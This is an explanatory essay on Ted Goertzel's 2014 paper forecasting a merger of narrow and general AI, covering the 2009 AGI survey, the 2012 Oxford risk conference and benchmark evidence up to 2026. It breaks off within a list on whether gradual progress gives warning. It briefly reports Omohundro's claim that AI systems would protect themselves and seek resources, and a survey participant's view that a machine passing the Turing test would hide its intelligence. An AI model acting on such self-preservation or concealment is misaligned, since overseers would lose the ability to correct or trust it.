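# Ted Goertzel's "The Path to More General Artificial Intelligence" (2014)

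## The author and the debate he joined, 2009 to 2012

"The Path to More General Artificial Intelligence" is a twelve-page paper by the sociologist Ted Goertzel, published in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. It is about how artificial intelligence (AI) might move from programs that each do one kind of task to systems with general ability. Goertzel forecast that for at least a decade, and more likely 25 years, AI would depend increasingly on research aimed at general intelligence. The paper came out of a conference in Oxford in December 2012, but Goertzel had been involved in the subject since at least 2009, when he helped run a survey of AI researchers.

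Goertzel is an emeritus professor at Rutgers University–Camden whose early career had little to do with computers. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the attitudes of Brazilian students to politics and education, and later published books on two Brazilian presidents. Social psychologists know him for *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994), in which he reported a survey of 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey. Most of them thought that several of ten conspiracy theories were at least probably true, and people who believed one were more likely to believe others, a pattern that later researchers have often replicated. His link to AI is through his son Ben Goertzel, a founder of the research community that took the name "artificial general intelligence", with whom he wrote a 1995 biography of the chemist Linus Pauling.

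### Narrow, general and strong AI

Narrow AI is software for one kind of task, such as playing chess or steering a car. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They say much the same of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have required new programming and people to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a person each time a new sort of task comes up.

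Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and solve problems across most domains, at about human level or above. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the subject, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007) describes the aim as the potential to solve problems in any domain, given the right experience, rather than an existing ability to do everything. Adams and colleagues borrow a more practical test from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who wanted a system that could be taught to do any of the thousands of jobs people are paid to do.

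In the debate around Goertzel's paper, "strong AI" means work aimed at general intelligence, more or less a synonym for AGI research. The philosopher John Searle had used the phrase in 1980 for a different idea, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. He rejected that claim with a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces sensible replies without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Forecasts about strong AI in the first sense don't address whether a machine would have a mind. A machine that did every paid job would count as strong AI in that sense, and Searle could still deny that it understood anything.

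The founders of AI aimed for general intelligence from the 1950s. According to Wang, several ambitious projects then failed to reach it, and in the 1970s and 1980s mainstream researchers turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions. Calls to return to the original goal reappeared between about 2004 and 2007. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had begun compiling a book titled *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2001, and it came out in 2006, the year about 40 researchers met for a first workshop. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so they started their own annual conference in 2008 and their own journal in 2009.

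They agreed more about what they were leaving behind than about their goals. Some wanted to reproduce the structure of the brain, others human behaviour, and others the general principles of rational choice. Wang thinks that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach another. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the community's work, Ben Goertzel (2014) thought it fairly straightforward to say what would count as success, such as a robot that graduates from university, but found measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic". This complicates forecasting a path from narrow to general AI, because two observers can look at the same new system and disagree about whether it is a step along the way.

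### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009 Ted Goertzel, Ben Goertzel and Seth Baum, a researcher who has since worked on global catastrophic risks, questioned 21 people at AGI-09, the community's second annual conference, in Washington, DC. They published a magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and a journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Eleven of the 21 were academics, six of them doctoral students. Most of the rest led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

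The method came from climate science. Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, names as the main model a study in which specialists had put numbers on their uncertainty about how airborne particles affect the climate. The AI version asked when a system would reach each of four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, that is, holding a conversation well enough to pass for a human
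- solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild
- doing science of Nobel Prize quality
- going beyond human intelligence altogether

Participants gave a best guess for each date and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent confident. They then answered again assuming that AGI research would receive $100 billion a year, but because of a typing error some read $1 billion. Eighteen of the 21 also replied to individual follow-up questions by email.

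The median participant gave a machine a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts. That 55-year spread reflects a typical participant's uncertainty, but participants also disagreed with one another. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post on the magazine article, Elhefnawy (2010) counted 15 of the 21 who expected a machine to pass by the 2040s. He counted 11 who expected superhuman intelligence by then and nine who answered "never". These are one reader's tallies and deserve some caution, but they suggest that participants fell into two camps, which a middle date such as 2040 doesn't show.

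The order in which participants expected the milestones is perhaps more interesting than the dates. Everyone put superhuman intelligence last or tied with another milestone, but they disagreed about the rest. One participant thought that Nobel-quality science would come before the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass for human would also have to hide how clever it was. Another warned that software might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". If that is right, software can reach a milestone without the general ability that people expected to come with it.

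The prospect of $100 billion a year in funding changed the forecast dates by only a few years. Several participants thought that so much funding would do harm, by drawing researchers into administration or by tying the field to a single approach, as they believed had happened in Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. One argued that "AGIs will be built upon tools that have been developed from previous tools", and that each generation of tools needs time to mature, whatever the budget. This is only one respondent's view, but it shows that the idea of general AI emerging step by step from existing tools was present among the people Ted Goertzel was surveying five years before his paper. Most participants also favoured designs that combined several techniques over relying on one.

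The survey's participants reached no consensus on danger. They were asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a profit-seeking company. Four put the probability above 60 per cent in all three cases. Most of the others thought that the developer mattered, but they disagreed about which one was the most dangerous. Some participants worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it.

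With only 21 respondents, the survey's result would be imprecise even if the sample were random. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixth-latest, and by Elhefnawy's count the sixth-latest date for the Turing test falls somewhere after the 2040s. The bigger problem is that the sample was not random. People who travel to a conference on AGI have mostly decided already that AGI is worth working on, and AI Impacts calls them "probably highly selected for being optimistic". One of the three survey authors was also a leader of the community under study.

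Later work supports the suspicion. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee put the same questions in 2018 to people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a third meeting that included that year's AGI conference. Those at the third meeting gave earlier dates and were more confident in them, and the difference held after allowing for occupation, region and gender. A 2006 poll also supports the suspicion. It asked academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In response, 41 per cent said in more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. Goertzel and colleagues mention this poll and describe their own results as broadly in agreement with it. That is hard to accept, because at most 18 per cent of the 2006 group expected success within half a century. The 2006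 question described a harder task than passing a Turing test, which may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

Goertzel and colleagues also concluded that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner". Because the survey drew its sample from believers, it can show only that a group of working researchers held this view, gave reasons for it and disagreed sharply about the details. Those reasons and disagreements are the part of the survey that is still useful.

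### The Oxford conference and its special issue

Danger was one of many items in the survey, but by 2012 it had its own conference, AGI-Impacts. The conference met at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December, alongside AGI-12, the fifth annual AGI conference. The organisers described it as the first conference on its subject in PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*. They were from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller led the academic side, with help from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and others.

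The call for papers, which Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* reproduces, included questions about how best to predict the impact of future intelligent machines, which lines of research to pursue or avoid, and whether methods of control could lead to security rules that engineers could implement. Another question was how to keep standards of rigour in a "non-experimental academic field", an early admission of the main weakness of this kind of work. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safety.

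According to Wang, most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, yet the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at the main AGI meeting stayed for the sessions on risk. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, thanked them for their openness. The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro each gave a keynote talk.

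Müller edited nine of these thirteen contributions, eight papers and Omohundro's keynote, into a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (volume 26, issue 3). So many of the submissions dealt with risks that he dropped the word "impacts" from the title. Omohundro warns about an agent whose only goal is to win at chess. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh test famous AI predictions, and Sandberg asks whether a computer emulation of an animal's brain could suffer. The issue also covers machine ethics.

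Müller's editorial argues that the subject deserves to be taken seriously even by people who doubt that AGI is near. He reasons that anyone would get off a plane that had a 3 per cent chance of crashing, so if the stakes include human extinction, a 3 per cent chance of dangerous AI is reason enough to do the research. The strength of this argument depends on whether the chance really is as high as 3 per cent, and the evidence for that was thin. Müller cited a poll he had carried out with Bostrom, in which experts thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050. But the poll had the same problem as the smaller 2009 survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AGI groups, including people at the Oxford conference itself, supplied over 40 per cent of the answers and gave the shortest timelines.

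Müller feared that the work could look "more like theological speculation than like science", and he left open whether AI would advance from fairly good to human level and beyond slowly enough for people to prepare, or quite rapidly. Ted Goertzel's paper was one of only two in the issue mainly about prediction. By June 2015 the journal's website had recorded 194 views of it, compared with 17,559 for Omohundro's, according to the contents page of *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

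## The 2014 paper and its argument

*The path to more general artificial intelligence* appeared online on 8 April 2014 and fills pages 343 to 354 of the special issue. In the abstract, Goertzel argues that the next period of AI development will require "a merging of narrow-AI and strong-AI approaches", based on a comparison of six areas of applied AI. The four-sentence abstract and the one-sentence summary in Müller's editorial give the thesis, the method and the names of the six areas, but not what Goertzel found in each.

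### The thesis

Goertzel expected a merger because he thought programmers, who had mostly made narrowly defined tools, now wanted to build software agents that could act independently in complex environments. For example, a program that plans a route for a human driver is a tool, while one that drives the car through traffic is an agent. He also thought the timing was good because computer power and the supply of data had grown exponentially over the previous 25 years, and researchers better understood what he called "the complex logic of intelligence".

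Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, gives the horizon of 10 to 25 years, which runs until 2024 at the earliest and probably until about 2039. Müller also attributes to Goertzel the view that most progress so far has been narrow and technical, and that the field will increasingly depend on strong AI.

The two versions are compatible but differ in emphasis. In the abstract, narrow and strong AI are used together, while in Müller's summary the rest of the field comes to rely on strong AI. Suppose engineers working on a narrow problem, such as translation, found a method that turned out to work for almost everything. AI would have become more general, as the paper's title suggests, but without much help from the people who had set out to build general intelligence. The abstract doesn't make clear whether that would count as a success for the forecast.

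### Six areas of applied AI

The six areas are heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and "sousveillance", and AI in medicine. Sousveillance is watching from below, as when citizens film the police. Goertzel calls his method a small-N comparative analysis, meaning he looked for a pattern in a few closely examined cases rather than in a statistical sample. Sociologists often use this method for events too rare for statistical analysis. In 1979, for example, Theda Skocpol compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and set them against countries such as Prussia and Japan, where comparable crises did not end in social revolution. The contrasting countries are important because a feature found in every revolution explains little if it is just as common where no revolution occurred.

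Goertzel's areas vary in scale, from a pacemaker that regulates one heart to a planning agency that tries to run a whole economy. His distinction between tools and agents suggests how these areas might fit together, although the examples that follow illustrate the distinction and are not his own findings.

The pacemaker is the simplest. A basic model detects each heartbeat through a wire and sends a small electrical pulse if no beat arrives within a set time, such as one second. Many models also contain a motion sensor, so that the heart speeds up when the patient climbs stairs. The device is too narrow to recognize when motion is a poor guide to what the body needs. A bumpy car ride can speed up the heart unnecessarily, and the sensor doesn't help a patient who is frightened while sitting still. A doctor who was present would understand both situations immediately, using general knowledge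 that the device lacks.

Manufacturers have dealt with part of the problem without that general knowledge, by adding a second sensor that tracks breathing, which is another narrow tool. Patients also have good reason to prefer a device whose behaviour engineers can test completely. On this reading, the pacemaker is evidence against the thesis, or at least shows that some applications can keep improving for a long time without strong AI. Goertzel may have had something more ambitious in mind, such as an implant that manages a patient's overall health, in which case this objection would be much weaker.

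Self-driving cars are a better example for Goertzel's argument. A driver has to understand a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or guess that a child may be following a ball into the road. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, and understanding them takes knowledge about people that has little to do with steering. Trading programs have a similar weakness, since those that rely on patterns in past prices can go badly wrong when the market does something new.

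Economic planning is the oddest item on the list, because it is as much a political project as an application of AI. A computer can work out how much steel an economy needs if someone supplies the right figures, but factory managers may have reasons to misreport them, and what people want keeps changing. *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance* (Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2017), which he later wrote with Ben and Zarathustra Goertzel, suggests that AGI might make central planning work better, possibly with an AGI "Nanny" in place of a central committee of politicians. It also describes an alternative closer to Marx's hope that the state would wither away. The 2017 paper presents general AI as opening up political choices, whereas the 2014 abstract treats it as something that programmers need.

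### From the cases to the forecast

Put together from the abstract and Müller's summary, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Progress in applied AI has so far come mostly from narrow tools.
2. Programmers now want software agents that can act independently in complex environments.
3. Narrow methods alone can't produce such agents.
4. Research on strong AI can supply what is missing.
5. Computer power, data and the understanding of intelligence have all improved enough to make this feasible.
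6. AI will therefore depend increasingly on strong AI for the next 10 to 25 years.

Neither source explicitly states the third and fourth steps, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them, and they are the weakest part of the argument.

The third step is weak because an agent can be independent without being general. A car that drove itself safely through any city would act independently in a complex environment, but it could only drive. Engineers might build one by combining many narrow systems and collecting a vast number of examples. General knowledge would plausibly help, perhaps a great deal, but building more capable agents does not necessarily require general intelligence. The words "more general" in Goertzel's title allow a modest reading in which each new agent only has to be somewhat broader than the last. That reading is easier to defend, but it also makes the forecast harder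 to prove wrong.

In the fourth step, Goertzel infers from what programmers need that researchers will be able to provide it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, thought that the field's history was full of such leaps. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Dreyfus compared them to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Müller counters with Bostrom's point that past over-optimism doesn't show that AI will never succeed. Dreyfus's objection applies less to Goertzel than to many forecasters, since Goertzel doesn't think that more narrow AI will be enough. He still needs some evidence that strong AI would do better, and in 2014 it had few practical successes.

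Goertzel's remarks about computer power and data don't fill this gap, because faster machines and more data help narrow AI too. Müller complains in his 2014 editorial that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil ignores the difficulties of AI by equating intelligence with computing power. That complaint would be unfair to Goertzel, who also cites a better understanding of intelligence. This is the only one of his three favourable conditions that specifically favours strong AI, but it is much harder to measure than the speed of a chip.

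Goertzel gives no reason in the abstract for choosing these six areas over, say, machine translation or web search. A mixed group is better than six similar cases, and this one seems to include at least one area, pacemakers, that could have counted against him. Skocpol could compare countries that had revolutions with countries that did not, but Goertzel had no cases in which the predicted outcome had already happened, because the merger of narrow and strong AI still lay mostly in the future. His cases could therefore show that narrow tools had run into limits, but not that strong AI would remove those limits.

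Six areas are also a small sample. Even if Goertzel had drawn them at random from every area of applied AI and all six had reached the same limit, the true share of areas with that limit could be as low as 61 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Because he chose the areas himself, it could be even lower. Six cases are enough to make a mechanism plausible and to suggest where to look for it, but not to choose between 10 years and 25. The longer horizon equals the 25 years of growth he mentions in the abstract, so he may have projected the recent past forward by the same distance, though this is a guess.

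### Pace and danger

Goertzel doesn't say in the abstract whether general AI would arrive gradually or through a sudden breakthrough. He also doesn't mention danger or warning signs there, although the paper appeared in an issue about risk. Müller doesn't address either point in his summary. A merger of existing approaches over 10 to 25 years sounds gradual, but that is an inference, and a slow merger could still end in a sudden jump.

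Ted Goertzel did take a position on pace elsewhere. *Call for Book Chapters* invited proposals by 15 February 2013, about two months after the Oxford conference, for a book he was editing with his son Ben. The two editors thought it likely that elements of human-level or superhuman AGI would "emerge gradually and unevenly over a period of years", so they wanted chapters on the effects of these technologies as they unfolded, more than on their mature forms. This is the clearest evidence that Ted Goertzel believed in gradual progress while his paper was awaiting publication. But he made the statement jointly with his son, and it is a single sentence in an invitation to contributors, with no supporting argument.

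The two editors also warned in their invitation that existing sociological and economic theories came from studying patterns in the past, and so could not be reliable guides to a future that might be very different. The same warning applies to the 2014 paper's method, because a small-N comparison of existing applications is also a study of past patterns. If the editors are right, the method should work best for the near future, while AI still resembles the systems Goertzel examined, and become less reliable towards the end of his 25 years.

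The book came out in 2015 as *The End of the Beginning*. Heylighen (2015), in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, lists its 21 chapters, the first of which is "Predicting the Age of Post-Human Intelligences", by Ted and Ben Goertzel. Judging by its title, the chapter is also about forecasting, but its subject is much bolder than merging two approaches to programming. The two projects also differ in vocabulary. Müller, who thought the term "singularity" was discredited among academics, noted with approval that no one in the journal issue used it for the future of AI. The Goertzels had opened their invitation by saying that "we are living on the brink of the Singularity", which they defined as a time when machines would be more intelligent than humans. They were writing for general readers, and they added that nobody knew when, or even whether, it would come. Still, anyone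 who knew Ted Goertzel only from the journal would have thought him a more cautious forecaster than he was.

### Reception

The paper attracted little attention in its first year. According to the contents page of *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, it was the fifth-most viewed of the issue's nine papers, ahead of Ben Goertzel's, which had 52 views. The citation databases on that page showed one article citing it. Omohundro's paper was much more widely read but had only two citations, so the whole issue was slow to enter the academic literature.

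Goertzel's paper was reprinted as chapter 4 of the book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Müller reports that the issue it first appeared in had about 20,000 downloads in its first year, and that the publishers suggested turning the issue into a book. Omohundro's paper accounted for more than three-quarters of the views on the contents page, so Goertzel's was probably reprinted largely because of the interest in Omohundro's. In the book, Müller repeated his one-sentence summary of Goertzel's paper almost word for word, with the same figures of 10 and 25 years. In two new chapters, Daniel Dewey discussed how to reduce the risk from a fast takeoff, and Mark Bishop argued that machines would never reach superintelligence because they would lack consciousness and understanding.

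## How the forecast has fared, 2014 to 2026

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) offer a way to judge Goertzel's forecast in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, the paper just before his in the special issue. They count any statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false. They sort predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios (if one thing happens, another will follow), plans that are supposed to work, and general claims about the field, such as that a certain approach must fail. They then ask whether the forecaster relied on a model of causes, a trend carried forward, a group of supposedly similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert.

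Predictions of when AI would arrive were poor in an analysis by Armstrong and colleagues, whose database held 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Experts' dates were about as scattered as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, excluding dates after 2100. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. One likely reason for the poor results is that AI forecasters seldom find out quickly whether they were right, and experts tend to do poorly without such feedback.

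Müller reports in his editorial that the five famous predictions examined by Armstrong and colleagues did poorly. The verdicts in their paper are more mixed, although all five predictors were overconfident. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, was very wrong about how hard its problems were, even though its organisers were as expert as anyone alive. Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade, but went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits. Two of the three predictions that Armstrong and colleagues drew from Searle's Chinese room argument held up, and it was too early to judge the third. Omohundro's claim that AI systems would try to protect themselves and gain resources worked better as a warning of what could happen than as a prediction of what would. Nine volunteers rated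 Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and 42 per cent of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues call this impressive for such specific claims, but one review that Kurzweil commissioned had scored him at 102 out of 108.

Goertzel mostly predicts an outcome and gives dates for it. He relies on six supposedly similar cases, a trend in computing and his judgement as a sociologist. The forecast would be wrong about direction if the leading systems of 2026 still did one job each, and about route if narrow methods had produced capable agents without help from work aimed at general intelligence. It would be wrong about dates if AI's dependence on such work had stopped growing before April 2024 or, on the longer horizon, if it stops before about 2039.

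### From single tasks to general models

Pennachin and Goertzel's 2006 book chapter *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* listed chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as typical specialities of narrow AI. By 2026 a single commercial model could attempt all of these except driving.

The change came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. To train a language model, engineers have it predict each next word in a text, then adjust the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Predicting the text of a court judgment takes different knowledge from predicting the text of a computer program, so a network has to learn something about each to improve at both. With enough text and computing power, one network acquires some competence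 in almost every subject people write about.

Engineers then train the model to follow instructions. Since 2024 they have also trained models heavily by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The resulting "reasoning models" write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model becomes an agent when engineers run it in a loop in which it uses a web browser or runs a program, receives the result and selects its next action.

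AI has moved in the direction Goertzel forecast, toward more general systems. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared general models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology, law, chip design and quantitative trading. In 2014, each field would have needed its own software. The general models are still unreliable, however. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning very strong at some things and weak at others.

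Goertzel deserves only moderate credit for forecasting that AI would become more general, since it would have been harder to foresee how. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a forecast by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, and this one passes easily. If the key inventions in deep learning had come five years later, AI would probably still have become more general, only later.

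The forecast's dates have held up so far. Companies were building products on GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, well before April 2024, and have come to rely on such models much more since. The 25-year version remains open until 2039, but it could become meaningless before then. If general models take over most of the work of narrow tools, little narrow AI will be left to depend on strong AI.

### Two readings of the route

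If "strong AI" is read as the AGI community's own designs, the forecast largely missed. The best known of these designs is OpenCog, a project led by Ben Goertzel. It had separate mechanisms for different kinds of memory, which were supposed to help each other when one had too many possibilities to search. According to an abstract in DynaPsych's *Table of Contents*, an early version controlled virtual pets and drew new conclusions from relationships extracted from text. The leading models of 2026 did not grow out of OpenCog; they are large neural networks from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

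Two points partly support the forecast. Ben Goertzel's 2014 survey included "emergentist" designs among the community's approaches, and neural networks fit that description because their abilities arise from many simple parts. A Usenet post by Horizon68 (2018), *Ben Goertzel on artificial intelligence*, also quotes him as expecting the shortest path to AGI to combine deep neural networks with logic systems. Present-day models are hybrids of a kind, since they write and run programs and pass proofs to checking software. But they rely mainly on the neural network and use the other software much as a person uses a calculator, whereas OpenCog's designers had intended to integrate the components much more closely.

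Under the other reading, strong AI means general methods, whoever invented them, and the forecast largely held. A company that wants an assistant for lawyers or programmers now usually starts from a general model and adapts it. Many of the people who built these models were also aiming at general intelligence. OpenAI made AGI its stated goal, and Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

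The main objection to this reading is that much of the technique came from narrow research. In 2017, Google researchers working mainly on machine translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Laboratories with more general ambitions then trained transformers on far more text and found that they could do much more than translate. This history fits the forecast of a merger in the abstract of *The path to more general artificial intelligence* better than it fits Müller's summary, in which the field relies on strong AI.

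Two of the three favourable conditions Goertzel cited, growth in computing power and growth in data, turned out to be very important. The third, better understanding of "the complex logic of intelligence", is harder to credit, because engineers obtained general abilities without understanding in much detail how their networks produce them. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where more work and resources will reliably reach a goal, from "insight", where someone needs an unexpected idea, and they consider grind much easier to predict. Deep learning needed a few insights, such as the transformer, but much of the progress since then has been grind.

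### Medicine, driving and trading

Goertzel's applied areas allow a more direct test, and medicine provides evidence for both sides. The example of narrow AI is a Swedish randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists used the score to decide whether one or two of them should read the image. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that radiologists using the software detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers appearing between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in reading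 workload, the news site ecancer reported in January 2026.

The software can only read mammograms, but it improved a medical service. The trial therefore counts against the idea that progress in applied AI will *require* strong AI.

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, is a better case for Goertzel. In the design Microsoft described in 2025, a general language model plays several doctors at once. One lists possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and another looks for mistakes. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) gave the system and a group of generalist physicians simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before reaching a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,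 the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

MAI-DxO is a general model inside a specialised product, which is close to the merger Goertzel described. Its evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's in one respect, because the cases were simulated and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. So far there is more evidence that the narrow tool in the Swedish trial helps real patients, though MAI-DxO covers a much larger share of a doctor's job.

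Self-driving cars are agents in complex environments, as Goertzel wanted, yet they remain fairly narrow. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but its cars could only drive. In a confusing situation, a car can request guidance from a remote worker, so people still supply some of the general knowledge it lacks. Specialised systems had already put driverless cars on the road when, in 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving system built on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA could draw on what Gemini had learned about the world, but it needed a lot of computing power and could take in only a few camera images at a time.

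The evidence on trading is thinner. The GDPx comparison by Kan and colleagues includes finance and quantitative trading, so developers evidently think general models could be useful there, but a benchmark can't show whether trading firms depend on them.

These areas suggest that "increasingly dependent" was a better forecast than "will require". General models have spread quickly into applied work, but some narrow tools have kept improving without them.

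### Steady on average, sudden on single tests

AI progress has been fairly steady by one widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than three dozen tests into one score. Epoch AI introduced it in 2025 because models kept reaching the top of individual tests, which then stopped distinguishing between them. The index needs at least four test results for each model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

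Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about six points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year afterwards. From the end of March 2025 to June 2026, eleven models set a new record, and none raised it by much more than three points. Even the index contains one sudden step, because the two trend lines are nearly five points apart in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

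That step may not have been general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before the change.

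In November 2026 the record score moved about six points above the trend, equal to about five months of progress. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, when the trend line stood at about 168. The trend's 90 per cent prediction range also reached about 174, so the result was surprising but not extremely so. Part of the gap may come from revisions, since Epoch updates its scores as data come in. For example, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the November newsletter gave it 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 within days, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the index's method, reports that its test for accelerations raised many false alarms on simulated data, so it is too early to say that the trend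 has changed again.

Results on a single test can look completely different. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports that Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent.

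The two patterns are compatible, and the mathematics behind such indices helps to explain why. In its index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI models the chance that a system answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones. Plotted against ability, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while ability is far below the difficulty, climbs steeply as the two meet and then flattens out near 100 per cent.

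Suppose a model scores 1 per cent on a test where every question is equally hard, and its ability then rises in four equal steps until it scores 70 per cent. Its scores would be about 1, 4, 13, 37 and 70 per cent. More than four-fifths of the improvement in the score comes in the last two steps, even though ability grew evenly. These figures are illustrative and don't show how models actually did on ARC-AGI-3 between March and November.

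An index smooths out such jumps because its tests differ in difficulty. When scores on one test rise sharply, scores on easier tests have already levelled off and scores on harder ones have barely moved. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the index does not reach a ceiling as long as scores on some of its tests can still rise.

Higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't necessarily reflect an even rise in ability. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, and the test setup also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than it did with the standard setup.

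The single number also does not show differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

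## Whether gradual progress gives warning

Goertzel's merger of narrow and strong AI over 10 to 25 years sounds reassuring, because slow change seems to leave people time to notice danger and deal with it. Spelled out, that argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes more capable in stages, without a great leap between them.
2. Companies put each stage to use before they build the next.
3. The systems fail in ways that people can see, while the damage is still limited.
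4. Companies and governments correct the problem before more dangerous systems arrive.

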